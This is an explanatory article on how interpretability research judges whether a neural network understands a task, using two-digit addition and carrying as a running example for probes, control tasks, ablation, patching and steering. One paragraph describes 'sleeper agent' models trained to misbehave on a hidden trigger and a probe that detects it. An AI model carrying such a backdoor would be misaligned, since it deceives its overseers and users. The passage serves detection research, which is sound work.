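# What it means for a neural network to understand a task: the criteria used in interpretability research

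## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. An automatic procedure called training changes those numbers until the outputs are good. The developers usually don't know how the resulting system works, and interpretability research tries to find out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the mechanistic branch of this research as the study of networks' inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers sometimes conclude that a network represents a concept, follows a certain algorithm or even understands its task. They have proposed several criteria, with different requirements, for when the evidence supports such a conclusion.

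### A network that adds

It is easy to find a neural network that continues the text "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. Children learn to do this sum by carrying. They add 7 and 4 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get 9.

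In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that language models add in the same way. The procedure has three intermediate quantities: the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The answer is the tens sum plus the carry, followed by the last digit of the ones sum.

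What would show that the network works out the carry? The example is a toy, but it has an advantage that most tasks lack. As *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) points out, for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a mechanism that a researcher proposes may be genuine or may only look plausible. For addition, researchers can write a candidate down in advance and say exactly what it predicts. (Nothing guarantees that the network uses the school method. A person can also add 30 to 64 and take away 3, which gives 91 without anyone asking whether 7 and 4 exceed 9.)

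### Why correct answers cannot settle it

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table with 8,100 rows, one for each ordered pair, can hold the correct sum of any two of them. Its row for 27 and 64 gives only the answer, 91. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, as does adding 38 and 15, but adding 21 and 64 does not. The table does not record this difference. Someone who sees only the questions and answers cannot tell whether the table or the carrying procedure produced the answers, because both give the same answer for every pair.

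They differ in how they reach the answer, and description length is a rough measure of that difference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts a lookup table, which records every detail, with a compressed description that exploits regularities. With pure memorisation, the description grows with the amount of data, while the length of a rule-based description depends on how complicated the rule is. A table of three-digit sums would need 810,000 rows, while the carrying procedure only repeats a step it already has. The paper adds that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and that one system can combine patches of memorisation with real understanding. The question of whether a given network uses a table or a rule may therefore not have a single answer.

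Testing the network on sums held back from training helps. A table of the training sums has no row for these, so success on them rules that table out. Such success does not show that the network carries, since rounding up and subtracting would also pass, and so might a patchwork of shortcuts that happens to cover the new sums. Language models are harder to test this way because they learn from so much web text that developers struggle to keep test questions out of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this contamination among the limits of behavioural testing. It also makes the more basic point that two models can give the same outputs for the same inputs and still compute them in radically different ways.

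Philosophers discussed an extreme version of this case long before language models. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) criticized the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The number of conversations that someone could type within an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines that a large team lists every one in which one party always responds sensibly, and stores the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that start with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

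The machine would pass, and cleverer questions would not expose it, because the list contains a sensible reply to whatever the judge might type. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough figure of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. People who want a workable test rather than a definition can still raise the objection. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends behavioural testing against Block and refers to a longer paper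 whose title states its thesis, that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The objection that a lookup table would be too large holds for conversation but not for two-digit addition. No complete table of conversations could be stored, so a system that keeps up through long, unforeseen exchanges isn't using one. A table for two-digit addition needs only 8,100 rows, which a network with billions of weights has ample room to store. Even when size rules out a table, it doesn't show which other procedure the system is using.

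Block's argument also does not require a system to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours throughout and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence. The argument rules out certain kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. Similarly, a network that rounds up and subtracts is adding, even though it does not carry.

The dispute over language models has partly taken this form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary view on which these models are real-world approximations of Block's machine, more flexible than a fixed table but still dependent on surface statistics about which words follow which. They reject this view, partly because the task on which developers train a model reveals little about how the model performs it. Yetman (2025),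 in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether a model runs an algorithm that works with internal representations or one that memorises and looks things up with some randomness. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out which kind it runs.

### What there is to look at

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the numbers set during training), adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the results, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The new list passes to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers in the lists change with every input. These numbers are the network's activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector.

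A vector with two entries can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is a line through the space of such vectors. How far a vector $h$ reaches along a direction $\phi$ of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries, written $\phi^\top h$. With $h = (3, 1)$ and $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. If this number were high for every addition problem with a carry and low for every one without, the carry would be a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, and $\phi$ would be the direction that encodes it. Researchers search for directions because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. They also note that some features do not lie along a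 straight line.

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in some models a whole number such as 27 is a single token. Given a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Training does not target addition specifically, so a model learns to add only to the extent that adding helps it predict text with sums in it.

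Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the text, and every layer adds something to that vector in two steps. First an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on the vector at each position separately. If $h_0$ is the vector at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$ add to it, then after layer $\ell$ the vector is

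$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The numbers 27 and 64 are at different positions, so the network can combine the 7 and the 4 only after an attention module has moved information from one position to another. The hypothesis that the network carries when it adds therefore implies that some layer writes the carry into the stream at some position, and that a later layer uses it.

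A researcher can also test the hypothesis with an intervention, which is a change made to the activations while the network is running. The researcher can remove a component's contribution (ablation), push the activations along a direction (steering), or replace them with those from another input (patching). Mueller and colleagues illustrate patching with the carry. The network runs on 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 exceeds 9 and the carry is 1, and separately on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first and changes nothing else. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32, because the ones digit stays the same and no 1 is carried into the tens. An answer of 32 is one piece of evidence, and a proper test repeats the swap over many pairs of sums. A researcher can't do this experiment on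 the table with 8,100 rows, because it has no carry to replace.

### Two things called understanding

In this literature, "understanding" sometimes refers to a network's grasp of a task, such as addition, and sometimes to a researcher's grasp of the network.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable definition of what it means for a researcher to understand a network. A person understands the network's decision-making process if they can use knowledge of the underlying mechanisms "to successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. An account of the mechanism that doesn't help anyone predict or change anything fails this standard, however convincing it sounds. The prediction must also be based on the mechanism.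 Someone who expects a network to get the next sum right because it got the last thousand right will usually be correct, but has learned nothing about how the network computes the answer.

There is less agreement on the network's side. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, which they find widely shared among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping the connections between its parts. For addition, that would mean treating 27 + 64 and 38 + 15 as two cases of the same operation. Yetman argues that language models have internal representations but deliberately takes no position on whether these amount to understanding.

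A researcher can understand a network that does not understand its task. Anyone can understand the lookup table completely, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, after a minute's explanation, but the table does not understand addition. The same is true of Block's machine. Conversely, a network might run a flawless general procedure that no researcher has deciphered. Explaining a network successfully is therefore not in itself evidence that the network understands anything, since the explanation may be that it looks up the answer.

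### What the tests ask

Experiments on a network's internals differ in how much they establish, and published claims do not always match what the experiments established. For example, Barez and colleagues note that saying an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than saying one has precisely identified the mechanism behind it. The tests for the adding network amount to six questions, each more demanding than the last.

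1. Is the information present, so that someone who sees only the activations can tell whether the sum has a carry?
2. Does the network use that information, so that changing it changes the answer in the way a different carry would?
3. Is the information about the carry itself, however the prompt words the sum, and not about something that often accompanies a carry, such as large digits?
4. Which attention modules and MLPs compute the carry and bring it to the place where the network settles the tens digit?
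5. Do those parts together follow the carrying algorithm, so that every replacement of an intermediate quantity has the effect that the algorithm predicts?
6. Does the same algorithm produce the answers to sums unlike any in the training data?

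## Reading information from activations with probes

To find out whether a network's activations contain the carry, researchers usually train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the carry from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the large literature applying this method to many networks and many properties of language, along with the objections to it. The main worry is that a probe may do well at a task by doing most of the computation itself, rather than by reading a result the network has already computed.

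### How a probe works

A researcher runs the adding network on a few thousand sums and records the vector $h$ at one layer and one position, say the last token before the answer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Each vector gets a label $y$, which is 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 otherwise. The researcher sets some of the sums aside, chooses a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, and searches it for the function that best fits the remaining $n$ examples:

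$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(h_i), y_i\big),$$

where $L$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The probe's accuracy is the share of the held-out sums for which $\hat f(h)$ equals $y$. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$, and predicts a carry if the result is positive. Other probes are small neural networks with one or more layers of their own.

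The probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with guessing. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to more than 9, so a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted "no carry" would be right 55% of the time. A probe could also score well by memorising which pairs of last digits produce a carry, if the sums are split at random into training and test sets. For example, 27 + 64 may be in the training set and 37 + 54 in the test set, and a probe that had memorised that 7 and 4 produce a carry would get the test sum right. Choosing some pairs of last digits and keeping every sum that uses them out of the training set prevents this.

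If the probe classifies 99% of such sums correctly, then the vectors at that layer and position differ systematically between sums with and without a carry, and a function from the chosen class can detect the difference, at least for sums like those tested. A low score is harder to interpret, because the class may be too simple or the examples too few. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) therefore derives a detectability threshold to determine when a probe's failure to find something is meaningful.

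### The information is already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the worry about probes precise. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $T$ is the property and $R$ the activations. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. For the carry, which 45% of sums have, $H(T)$ is about 0.99 bits.

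By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on an input can add information about the property. The text "27 + 64" already determines whether there is a carry, so the activations cannot contain more information about it than the text does. If every input leads to different activations, they also contain no less, because one could recover the input from them. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, an early language model from Google, and note that the argument is not specific to BERT. A powerful enough probe could recover both numbers from the activations, add the last digits and output the carry, even if the network had never computed it.

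Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. In their framework, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the property, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information. They compared BERT's vectors with simple word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the largest gain was 12%, in English. Some estimated gains were negative, which the theorem rules out. Probes trained on limited data evidently measure how easy the information is to extract as well as how much there is, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work study this ease.

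Given the theorem, a positive result is informative only about which information has reached a given position. A single position doesn't necessarily have information about the whole input. If a probe finds the carry at the last token, then something about both last digits has reached that position.

### The case for simple probes

The main argument for linear probes is also about how easily information can be extracted. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and each layer of a network begins with the same operation. If a linear probe can read the carry, then a unit in the next layer could read it in one step. A probe with several layers may find information that the rest of the network would need several layers to use.

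However, even a linear probe can do some of the computation itself. Suppose a vector has ten entries for the last digit of the first number and ten for the last digit of the second, where the entry for the actual digit is 1 and the others are 0. The vector doesn't combine the two digits, but a linear probe can still tell whether they add up to 10 or more by weighting each entry by its digit, adding the results and checking whether the total exceeds 9.5. For 27 and 64 the total is 11, and the probe is right for every other pair too. It could not reliably tell from the same vector whether the sum is odd, because that depends on whether exactly one of the digits is odd, which no sum of separate contributions from the two digits can capture. How much a linear probe's success shows about the network's own computation therefore depends on the property.

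The opposite complaint is that linear probes miss properties that a network encodes nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to find the word on which each word of a sentence grammatically depends. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right, against 89.0% for the simpler bilinear probe, which multiplies pairs of vectors. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity when either is the only measure, and proposes judging probes by the trade-off between them.

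### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's main proposal was to test how well the same kind of probe learns meaningless labels. In their real task, the probe assigned each word in a text one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

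They trained the probes on the first layer of ELMo, a network from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

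Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there and helps a probe guess the part of speech.

For the adding network, a control task could label each of the 100 pairs of last digits by coin flip. The test sums would have to use pairs that also appear in the training sums, because a new pair's label would be unpredictable. This control would detect a probe that memorises pairs, but not one that adds the digits. A linear probe on the imaginary vector with twenty entries would have high selectivity even though the vector contains no carry, because about twenty weights are too few to fit 100 random labels.

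Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. They argue that choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learns little by itself. A probe that could learn the tags unaided should succeed whatever activations it received.

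Researchers still use control tasks and now design them around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 in AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

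### Networks that have learned nothing

Another baseline is a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, only 0.9 percentage points less than a probe on the trained first layer. A probe could therefore reach nearly the same accuracy without anything those layers had learned.

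Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. A wide layer with random weights computes so many functions of the input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth property. In their simulation, an untrained layer about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to predict a pair of coordinates almost perfectly.

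In practice, training does make a difference. The same researchers probed DINOv3, an image model from Meta, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the positions that it predicts, was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy, or 0.66 after they tuned the untrained copy's probe better. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the positions explain. This was 18% for the trained model and 2% for the untrained one, a much clearer contrast than the probe gave.

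They also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, so part of what the probes had found was specific to the style. The reversed measure is less suitable for properties like the carry. The carry is one yes-or-no fact among the many things a language model has to track, so it could matter while explaining hardly any of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates such properties.

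### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) directly measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits when $p = 0.99$.

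Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the cost must include conveying it. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

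$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m),$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ labels gives to the correct label $y_m$ when it sees the activations $h_m$. If a few examples are enough to learn the property, the later blocks cost little and the code is short.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a large probe. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. By accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the random tags better. But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the code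 was never shorter for them. Code length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly. In another part-of-speech test, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

This largely provides the definition that Pimentel and colleagues had asked for, but it does not show whether the network or the probe did the computation. The twenty-entry vector would give a short code for the carry because the probe only has to learn a simple rule.

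### Properties the task does not need

A network may also encode a property that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They took a standard collection of sentence pairs and kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense is the same in all these pairs, so it cannot help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection. They then probed both networks for tense, using new sentences on which guessing would be right half the time.

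The probe scored 82.79% on the network for which tense was useless and 82.93% on the other. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the scores were 78.81% and 79.53%, and for the object 75.48% and 76.11%. These figures are for one of four designs, and the others gave similar results. The probe could not have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that revealed the answer in its training sentences did not recur in its test sentences.

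Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two networks. Their automatic sorting by tense agreed with the probe's labels on only 89% of sentences, so the training pairs may have included some other tenses. An artificial task avoids that problem. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, while the letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes could detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although this had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks encoded less of this information.

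The finding means that a network doesn't necessarily add by carrying just because a probe can read the carry from its activations. A language model learns from all kinds of text and may represent carries for some other reason, or for no reason.

### How researchers use probes now

In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat probing as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. Under their definition, probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability. They ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that works, show results for all layers and not just the best one, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. They also ask researchers to check that a network uses a property before claiming that it does, for instance by erasing the information and seeing whether the output changes.

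A warning system does not need that last step. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, then subtracted its average activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". The difference gave a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it worked because the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. This makes detection easier, but it also means that the direction reveals little about the mechanism.

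Claims about understanding require stronger evidence from a probe. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* reported in 2026 that language models can tell improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, and presented this as a sign of something like an understanding of the real world. In the study behind the report, *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sentences that differ in a word or two, such as ones about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of its partner, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction. When the probe compares two new sentences, it classifies the one whose activations lie further along this direction as more probable,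 or more possible, so guessing would be right half the time.

This probe can memorise little, because the researchers fitted only an average and a choice of layer. They also tested it on other people's data, and applied directions from sentences that break laws of physics to sentences about biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions matched or beat the probabilities that the models gave the sentences, and beat random directions. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. Results for smaller models were mixed.

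The activations also tracked people's uncertainty about what is possible. When people were asked whether someone could stay awake for five hours, five days or five years, 100%, 53% and 5% said it was possible. A formula fitted to positions along three of the directions in Google's Gemma 2 9B predicted 94%, 67% and 25%, while one fitted to the model's sentence probabilities predicted about 60% for all three.

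This is good evidence that the information is there and easy to read, although the baselines did not include an untrained network. It is less clear what the information is about, because positions along the direction between improbable and impossible also correlate with how likely, imaginable, sensible and grammatical people find a sentence. Lepori and colleagues say this makes the direction hard to interpret. They have only preliminary evidence that the models use the directions. When they pushed the activations of Gemma 2 2B towards "impossible", the model continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with words such as "telescope" and "microscope".

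## Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe can read the carry even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the network uses the carry, a researcher has to change the activations and let the rest of the network run. Ablation, patching and steering all do this, but they replace the original activations with different things, so a change in the output means something different in each case.

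### Ablation

Ablation replaces the activations of some part of the network with values that carry no information about the current input, usually zeros or the part's average over many inputs. The part can be an attention module, an MLP, a single unit or a direction. Barez and colleagues give two scores for the result. Let $\bar M$ be the network's average performance on a task, $\bar M_{-S}$ its performance after the researcher ablates a set of parts $S$, and $\bar M_{S}$ its performance after the researcher ablates everything except $S$. Then

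$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{\bar M_{-S}}{\bar M}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{\bar M_{S}}{\bar M}.$$

Suppose the network gets 96% of sums right. When we ablate two attention modules and one MLP, it gets 24% right, so the necessity of these three parts is $1 - 0.24/0.96 = 0.75$. When we ablate everything except these three parts, it gets 60% right, so their sufficiency is $0.60/0.96 = 0.625$.

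The sufficiency and necessity scores can differ greatly. If a network contains two complete copies of a mechanism, each copy has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the other copy can perform the task without it. A module that only moves digits from one position to another may have a necessity near 1 and a sufficiency near 0.

The scores also depend on how accurate guessing is. If the task is only to say whether a sum has a carry, always answering "no" is right 55% of the time. If an ablation removed all of a network's information about carries and the network fell back to this guess, its accuracy would drop from 96% to 55%, a relative loss of only 43%.

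A part can be necessary for addition without being involved in carrying. For example, ablating the module that moves the digits would ruin subtraction as well as addition. Barez and colleagues therefore propose a specificity score, which divides the effect on the task of interest by the sum of the effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If the ablation lowers performance by 72 percentage points on addition, 60 on subtraction and 48 on counting, the specificity for addition is $72/180 = 0.4$. They also recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage lowers performance somewhat.

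### Amnesic probing

A researcher can also ablate a property wherever it appears in a vector. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test whether the properties that are easy to read in BERT are also the ones that matter. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final vectors, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. Before any removal, it got 94% of the words right.

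| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
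| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt the network's performance. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Six properties are few for a correlation, but individual results show the same mismatch. For example, a probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt performance.

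The positive results vary in strength. The more directions were removed, the greater the damage, and removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. For the 45 parts of speech, the gap between 12.3% and 56.5% is much better evidence that the information itself matters. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the altered network and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

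The negative results apply only to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The word BERT had to predict was also included in its input in this experiment. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

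*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) notes that such amnesic methods are limited because they delete information rather than changing it. Deleting the carry should cause mistakes, but so should almost any other damage to the network. Changing the carry from 1 to 0 lets researchers make a much more specific prediction.

### Patching

Take the sums 17 + 25 = 42 and 10 + 22 = 32. They have the same tens digits, and their answers have the same last digit, but only 17 + 25 has a carry. A researcher runs the network on 10 + 22 (the source), stores the activations of some part, and puts them into a run on 17 + 25 (the base). Let $M$ be the score that the network gives to the answer 32 minus the score it gives to 42. The usual measure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

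$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{base}}}.$$

If $M$ is −6 in the base run, 4 in the source run and 3 after the patch, the recovery is $9/10 = 0.9$. The part then holds most of what makes the network answer the two sums differently. Barez and colleagues warn that the measure can go above 1 or below 0 and becomes erratic when the two runs hardly differ.

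A part can have high recovery without holding the carry. In a late layer, the network may already have computed 32, and the patch would copy that finished answer. The example from Mueller and colleagues distinguishes these cases by using 30 + 47 as the source, so that copying a finished answer would give 77 instead of 32.

Researchers can also patch a single direction $\phi$ of length one and leave the rest of the vector alone:

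$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \phi\,(\phi^\top h_{\text{source}} - \phi^\top h_{\text{base}}).$$

This makes the test more precise, because the other information in the vector stays unchanged. But a researcher who searches many directions may find one that produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations, $h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output shifts in the predicted way as $\alpha$ grows, later layers respond to that direction. Anthropic used steering to make a version of its model Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

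*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early example, a network with 4,096 units trained on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. The training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one unit tracked this. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, only slightly below the 92.88% reached by a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

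They then had the network write reviews while they held this "sentiment neuron" at a fixed value. At 1, the network wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes contained praise. Radford and colleagues thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

The experiment shows that the unit can influence what the network writes. It is weaker evidence about how much the network normally depends on the unit, because Radford and colleagues printed random samples without counting how often the tone matched or reporting the effect of ablating the unit. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the unit's role in prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, consider the 2019 results unclear and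 still use the unit as an example of a network modelling the writer's state of mind.

A direction can also steer a network without encoding anything about the input. Sutter and colleagues found that pretrained models have strange steering directions, such as one that adds a constant to the results of arithmetic. A direction that subtracted 10 would turn 42 into 32, which would look like removing a carry even if the network had never computed one.

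### The Jacobian lens

Probes identify directions that correlate with a property, and researchers can test only afterwards whether those directions affect anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start from the effects instead. Their Jacobian lens identifies the words that an activation vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

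Consider a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. It spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each entry of a final vector changes with each entry of $h_{\ell,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

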